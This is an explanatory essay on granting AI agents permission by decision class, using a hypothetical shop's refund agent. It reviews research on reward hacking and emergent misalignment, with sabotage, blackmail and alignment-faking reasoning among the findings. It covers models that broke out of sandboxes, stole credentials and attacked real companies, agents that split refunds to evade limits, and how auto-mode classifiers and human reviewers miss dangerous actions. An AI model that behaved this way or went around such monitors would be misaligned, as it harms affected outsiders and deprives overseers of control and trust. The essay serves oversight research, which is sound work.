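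These losses matter more to the shop than the averages suggest, because the shop gives permission where the old agent is already nearly perfect. If the old agent gets 99% of small refunds right, a new model can correct at most the remaining 1%. If the new model also gets wrong 3% of the refunds the old one got right, the failure rate roughly triples even if it corrects every old error, and this can happen even if it is better at the shop's work as a whole. The losses would probably be smaller on easy decisions than on these exam questions, but they would have to be below about 1% to keep the failure rate from rising.

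Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested ways to predict which questions a new model would get wrong after the old one had got them right. Across six updates of small open models, no signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, but for computer code it was more useful to compare the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer. In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, and only one trial produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

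### What survives a change of model

Some findings about an old model still hold for its replacement. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that make a model zoom in on part of a screenshot before it clicks. They measured how much each program helped a Claude model, then switched to a larger one, first from Haiku to Sonnet and then from Sonnet to Opus. No program detectably switched from helping to harming or the reverse. In three of four settings, the old decisions about which programs to keep were as good as any possible.

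The kind of work made a bigger difference than the model. The programs improved accuracy by 10 to 18 points on one set of desktop tasks, but either made no difference or lowered it by up to 10 points on another. That supports giving permission by kind of work, even for an action as general as zooming in.

However, Zhang and colleagues stress that no program's value flipped in their study, so it can't show what happens when one does, and they tested only moves to a larger model from the same company. They also asked whether a tool helps on average, which is a coarser question than the shop's, and the answer can stay the same while hundreds of individual cases change.

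The shop's permission should therefore name the model version as well as the agent, because a supplier can replace the model overnight. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of valuable cases, including past failures, after each change. The shop should add many cases that the old agent handled correctly, because a set of past failures would mostly reveal improvements. It should also run each case several times.

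### One bad habit, misconduct elsewhere

In the tests described so far, the agents were trying to do the task. In experiments on disposition, researchers instead train a model to do something wrong in one area, then check how it behaves in others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. In a control experiment, training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code alone was therefore not the cause, and the effect seemed to depend on the model deceiving its user.

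Later work confirmed the effect but found it inconsistent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples. Susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relation to model size, and two models with similar overall rates of misconduct could misbehave in different ways. Deception increased most consistently. Each model was trained only once on each set, so some of the variation may be due to chance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found that minor features of the examples could change it. A few good examples seemed to correct the models' behavior almost at once, but the length of the answers largely explained the improvement.

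*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the bad training examples in the model's internal representation before the harmful training. After the training, models gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The researchers reported the model layer with the best correlation and averaged questions in groups of up to 20, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, reduced misaligned answers by about half on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misconduct as broad but uneven.

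If misconduct fades as tasks become less similar, a bad habit in one area does not necessarily make an agent untrustworthy in others. But this offers the shop limited reassurance, because its refunds, replacements and late returns come from the same customers under the same general instructions. The model may therefore treat them as similar tasks, even if none of them resembles writing computer code.

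### Cheating that spreads

A developer can accidentally teach a customer-service agent to cheat, though nobody would deliberately train one to deceive people. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded based on a score. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might end the program before the tests run so that none can fail.

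In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks whose scoring they knew to be flawed. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be well behaved. Ordinary safety training in a chat format made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

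In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly 100% of the time by the end. They also measured other misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. This misconduct rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

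One sentence in the training instructions largely prevented cheating from leading to other misconduct. When the instructions stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to cheat, but their scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never cheated. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested, so they may not work for every model.

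Jose and Stastny also used about 56,000 invented documents to try to teach the model that reward hacking was acceptable, before it learned to cheat. The model defended this view in interviews and debates, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. So the shop would learn little from asking an agent what it thinks of exceeding a refund limit.

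A model that learns to cheat in training may misbehave across very different kinds of work, but only where there is a score to gain. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks from Anthropic's normal training that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. But when there was no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

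### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Qi and colleagues report that it was very hard to tell from ordinary tests of good behaviour that anything was wrong with this model. That is a problem for anyone who grants permission based on tests. OpenAI's post describes a general version of this problem, in which a model forms an idea of who or what is grading it and behaves in the way it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a score in training, a test before release or a monitor that watches the model while it works.

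A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would at work. It may also behave worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, as in some incidents that the next section covers. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of Petri, its tool for automated behaviour tests, with more realistic scenarios to make models less likely to notice that they are being tested. Jose and Stastny used Petri for part of their study.

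The shop's invented customers have this weakness too. An agent may notice that every order number starts with 999, or that all the customers write like the same person. Reusing real past messages would help. The shop could also compare how often the agent oversteps in tests and in a sample of live decisions. A clear gap would mean the test results can't substitute for the live record.

### Why one breach can outweigh a hundred clean decisions

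These experiments suggest that an agent's success in one decision class may be only weak evidence of how it will do in another, but misconduct in one class may be strong evidence against the whole agent.

Suppose one agent in 20 is disposed to get around its limits. Such an agent does so in only 1% of its decisions, because the other decisions give it no reason to, while a sound agent oversteps by mistake in 0.01% of its decisions. After 100 clean decisions, the chance that the shop has a bad agent falls from 5% to 1.9%. A single breach would instead raise it from 5% to 84%.

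Clean decisions are evidence that an agent is good only if the agent had a reason to misbehave when it made them. A question about opening hours gives it no such reason, so a bad agent answers as well as a good one. If the chance that the agent is bad starts at 5%, it is still 5% after 10,000 such answers.

The breach is strong evidence only if sound agents rarely do the same thing. If they overstepped by mistake in 0.5% of decisions, one breach would raise the chance that the agent is unsound to just 9.5%. The details of a breach therefore matter, because they can help show whether it was a mistake. An agent that refunds $52 because it added the postage has probably made a mistake, while one that splits an $80 refund in two and notes that this avoids the approval step probably did so deliberately.

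The arithmetic concerns the agent's disposition, so it extends to other classes of decision only if the agent has the same disposition there. There is some reason to think so, because the same model makes every kind of decision. Skill at closing accounts, by contrast, also depends on tools and data that refunds don't use. In the experiments, misconduct carried over from programming to behavior as different as blackmail.

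### What would count against the asymmetry

The experiments show that training a bad habit into a model can produce others, but the shop sees a bad habit and has to guess where it came from. The models that Jose and Stastny trained with the extra sentence cheated as much as the rest but did little else wrong, so an observer who saw only the cheating could not have told the two groups apart.

Cheating is also common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the AI safety organisation MIRI, describes agents that often write solutions to fit the tests or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. If most agents in use do this, catching one hardly distinguishes it from the others. Such widespread cheating could mean that all of them deserve less trust, or that this kind of cheating is weak evidence of how an agent treats customers.

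A direct test would compare many agents to see whether those that split refunds to get under a limit also break more rules in another class of decision, such as by skipping identity checks before changing a login email. The agents should be about equally competent, because a weak agent might do both by mistake. If the agents that split refunds skipped no more checks than the rest, the case for suspending the whole agent after one breach would largely fail. The case would also be weaker if misconduct spread only between decisions more alike than refunds and login changes, or if correcting one instruction usually ended the misconduct and agents showed none in tempting test cases from other classes.

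Until someone runs that test, the shop can base its response on the likely motive. If its agent splits the $80 refund, the shop could withdraw permission for refunds, replacements, discount codes and login changes, where the agent might also gain from getting around a rule, but still let it answer questions. It could then give the agent a few hundred cases in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to satisfy the customer. The shop should also reread its own instructions, because a rule that "no refund may exceed $50" allows two refunds of $40 unless the limit explicitly applies to the whole order.

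## Records of deployed agents and the people who supervise them

Programmers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, so coding agents provide the fullest record of how people give permission. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Most commands are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a company's data or publish its passwords. Programmers make the same choice as the shop by picking from a menu of settings, and the agents' developers can count how often programmers pick each one.

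### Rules, sessions and classifiers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets programmers write rules for each tool or command. According to Anthropic's documentation, an "allow" rule lets a command run without approval, an "ask" rule requires approval first, and a "deny" rule blocks the command. If several rules match, deny rules override ask rules, and both override allow rules, however specific the allow rule is. When the agent asks to run a project's tests, the programmer can approve that one run or tell Claude Code not to ask about that command again in that project.

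Competing products work similarly. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* shows how to allow every command of the version-control program Git except the one that sends code to a shared server. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the code editor VS Code has separate permissions for reading and editing a file, and approving a website doesn't approve its subdomains.

These rules give permission by decision class, but they match a command's wording rather than its effect. A rule against "git push" misses the command when an extra option appears between the two words. Microsoft therefore calls its automatic approval of terminal commands a convenience, "not a security boundary". The split $80 refund gets past the shop's limit in the same way.

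Programmers can also approve everything at once. VS Code's "Allow all" setting lets the agent use every tool without confirmation for the rest of the session, and Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot have equivalents. Programmers who use these settings trust the whole agent for a limited time. GitHub strongly recommends doing so only in an isolated environment, where a mistake can't damage anything valuable.

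The newest option is a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions before they run. It is called auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex and Assisted permissions in VS Code. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic says that in current versions, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations that use the settings for American health-privacy law.

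| Setting | What the person trusts | Equivalent in the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A kind of command | Refunds under $50 need no approval | An action can fit the rule and still do harm |
| Session-wide approval | The agent, for a limited time | The agent may do anything this afternoon | Nobody checks an action before it happens |
| Classifier | The second model's judgement of each action | A second model reads each refund before the shop pays it | The second model also makes mistakes |

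Codex combines these settings with a sandbox, a restricted area that the agent can't leave without approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that by default the agent can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder but has no internet access. The sandbox limits the damage even if the agent misreads its instructions, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular command.

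### How auto mode decides

Claude Code checks the programmer's own rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit most project files without further review, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. In auto mode, it ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it at length. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the person for approval.

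The classifier sees what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it that an action is safe, or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which could include an attacker's hidden instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks information. If the agent wants to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't see whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

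A long list of rules defines which actions need special justification, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security. The classifier checks the user's messages for consent to these actions. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. Under the current rules, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval covers one action unless she explicitly extends it to later ones.

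Auto mode thus bases permission on both decision type and task. The type of decision determines whether an action needs consent, and that consent has to come from the current task. Similarly, the shop could let its agent close an account only if a verified customer has requested that closure in writing. The agent would need the request even if it had handled other closures well.

The classifier's errors, in Anthropic's first tests, depended heavily on the second stage.

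| What Anthropic tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed.

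In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite shared history. In others, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. These errors resemble those of an organisation that pools track records too freely, because permission for one action is extended to a more dangerous one.

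### Approving without reading

Before auto mode, people approved nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first put the rate at 93%, then at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's reviewing model approved about 99% of the requests it received, but refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

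To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands. The published counts break down as follows.

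| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89.0%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 89.6%. A person who approves out of habit therefore stops almost nothing that the classifier misses, though they may still feel responsible for the result.

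The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and they knew the code less well. But even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch fewer than half as many as auto mode did.

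Anthropic sells the product, and the study compares auto mode with typical reviewers, not careful ones. In an earlier account, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each command closely, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed and wants more independent tests.

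The evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the job. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. If the systems flagged more auto mode sessions for trivial reasons, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if those sessions caused just as much serious harm.

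Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The company ran each attack ten times, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This would put the success rate below 0.42% if all 720 attempts were independent, but only below 4.1% if repeats of the same attack always ended the same way. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

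People approved out of habit long before AI agents existed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 3%. The article also cites *Habituation at the Gate*, an analysis of more than 11,000 code reviews involving AI agents, in which the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points over time and written comments fell by 22%. Better code could explain part of that change. Utah's doctors could fall into the same habit when approving renewals.

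### What programmers do with the settings

People who tire of permission prompts can write rules to avoid them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Of all active users, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. About 97% of the people who wrote allow rules for shell commands had therefore given the agent almost unlimited permission. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command that began with "python".

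These people nominally set permission by decision type, but the type they chose covers almost anything the agent might do. A shop manager who allowed "anything that uses the customer database" would make the same mistake. Some users may have saved a narrower rule by clicking "don't ask again", but Anthropic does not report how many did.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change with experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it stops.

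Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. A person who approves every step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is also too late if the agent has already deleted data.

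Full automatic approval gives an agent permission to act for a whole session, rather than permission to make one kind of decision. The study therefore suggests that many people move towards giving permission by agent as they gain experience. But it can't show that they trust all of an agent's skills equally. A programmer might switch on automatic approval only for a project without valuable data, and the log would not record her reason.

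The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The data on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions a few months later used the product heavily. People who dislike automatic approval may use the product less and never reach 750 sessions. Because Claude Code required approval by default at the time, part of the increase may also come from users who wanted more automation from the start and later found the setting.

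Usage logs record what people allowed but not whether they were right to allow it. Anthropic has one result on outcomes, from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models and more skilled users could produce both changes, so the figures don't show that less supervision improved the work.

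The study also covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model labeled each action without seeing what happened before or after it, so it could miss a later human review. The low share of irreversible actions also reflects the kind of work, nearly half of which was software engineering. The shop's agent regularly emails customers, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action.

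### Permission for a simulation, used on real systems

A permission that is sensible in one setting can be harmful in another. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

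The models had permission to attack an invented target in a closed exercise, but they attacked companies that had not consented. Breaking into a practice machine and breaking into a company's machine are different decision classes because the setting differs, even if the commands are identical. A long, clean record in the exercise would not show whether a model stops when the exercise turns out to be real.

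Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the test because it shared a name with the fictional one. In another, an unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In the third, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. It published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

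The researchers then restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. The research model usually carried on when restarted, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when the signs of a real system became clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

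In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now also blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. The incidents therefore differ from the broad misconduct in experiments on emergent misalignment, but they still concern the models' disposition, since the models had the skill to do the work.

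Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Nearly all of those records came from situations that gave a model no comparable opportunity, so dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate in a real system could be lower.

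The incidents also support auto mode's practice of ignoring the agent's explanations. In a later test, monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Properly isolating the test machines would have prevented all of them without relying on anyone's judgement.

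When the shop tests account closures on invented customers, it should take the same precaution and give the test tool no access to real accounts. If the tool is connected to the live database, a mistaken closure will affect a real customer, even if the shop has told the agent that the accounts are fake. The shop also should not tell the agent that this is a test, because that could change how the agent behaves.

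### Whether people can hold separate trust

Permission by decision class requires a supervisor to trust an agent with some decisions, such as refunds, while doubting it on others, such as login changes. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish three ways trust can fit a machine's abilities. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in ability. If the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 10% and the supervisor's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine in general.

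A supervisor can be well calibrated on average but have poor specificity. For example, someone who expects the shop agent's overall error rate of 0.4% on every task will badly underestimate the errors in login changes, where the rate was 10%. Lee and See also include changes over time in specificity, so a supervisor should notice when a refund process that was reliable last month breaks after an update.

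Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use the example of a car with several automatic functions. If the adaptive cruise control fails, a driver may lose trust in that function alone, which they call component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, the driver also loses trust in the other functions.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight while keeping a moving target in view. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. People tended to treat the two aids as one system, so the faulty aid lowered their reliance on the sound one. Geels-Blair and colleagues (2013) also found that a faulty aid reduced reliance on sound ones in a simulated aviation task.

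Such spillover wastes time when people double-check a reliable aid. It is more dangerous if hundreds of good answers lead the supervisor to trust the agent with account closures.

Some spillover is reasonable for an AI agent, though. Unlike the aids in these experiments, which worked independently, the shop's twelve decision classes share one model, so an error in one can be evidence about the others. As with the split refund, the supervisor has to find out why an error happened before deciding how much to lower her trust.

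People sometimes trust a machine more with one task than with another. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), Soh and colleagues showed people a robot succeeding or failing at some tasks and asked how much they trusted it with others. Trust changed more for tasks that resembled the ones they had seen. Trusting a robot task by task is more discriminating than trusting it as a whole, but it relies on apparent similarity, which was a poor guide in the surgical records and the benchmark comparisons.

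An experiment with management consultants shows how much misplaced trust in AI can harm people's work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group one of two kinds of work, with or without GPT-4. The first, developing and marketing a new product, suited the model, and consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. The second was a business problem whose answer depended on details in interview notes that the model tended to overlook. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also briefly trained to use it.

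Both assignments looked like normal consulting work, and the consultants had no list of what the model did badly. Training did not help them recognise the assignment it was bad at. However, different consultants did the two assignments, so the experiment doesn't test whether one person can learn to trust a model with one and doubt it on the other. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which would probably solve the assignment it did badly, but users will have the same difficulty with any model whose weaknesses they can't see.

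Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their view of a model's ability on one question after seeing its answer to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led them to trust it where it still failed. A shop that buys a better model may therefore need stricter limits until its staff learn where the new model goes wrong.

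### How many classes a supervisor can manage

None of these experiments gives a maximum number of classes. Keller and Rice's participants had trouble keeping even two aids apart, but they were also busy with another task and had little time to learn. Software can keep a separate error record for each class, even if there are a hundred, and a supervisor who can see these records should do better because she doesn't have to remember them.

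The number of decisions matters at least as much as the number of classes. At 10,000 decisions a month, the shop's supervisor would see about 330 a day if she had to approve every one. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. If the supervisor approved only login changes, she would see about seven a day. With three account closures a week and, say, ten large refunds a day as well, she would still see fewer than twenty a day, which she could check properly.

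At a cautious estimate, one person can closely supervise two or three classes at a time if each produces only a few cases a day. The evidence is limited, and a specialist with good tools might manage more. The other classes can share a few simple arrangements. Questions and cancellations might go ahead without approval and be checked afterwards, while small refunds and replacements go ahead with a sample reviewed. The supervisor then has three procedures to remember instead of twelve, and the software still raises an alarm if results in one class get worse.

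The way the shop presents a case also affects how well she can judge it. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual prompts. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because it was dangerous, but they had evidently thought about it. A supervisor can make a decision if she sees the customer's complaint, the tracking record and the proposed refund together, but she has little basis for one if she sees only "Approve $80 refund?"

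The shop can test its supervision by adding invented requests with known errors to the reviewer's queue, as Weber and Taneja suggest, and making sure that approving one has no effect. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true catch rate is probably between 68% and 99%. If she catches three, her approval offers little protection. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about three of the 20 login changes the agent mishandles each month in the earlier example. With a catch rate that low, the shop would do better to give her fewer cases, add an automatic identity check or stop the agent from changing logins at all.
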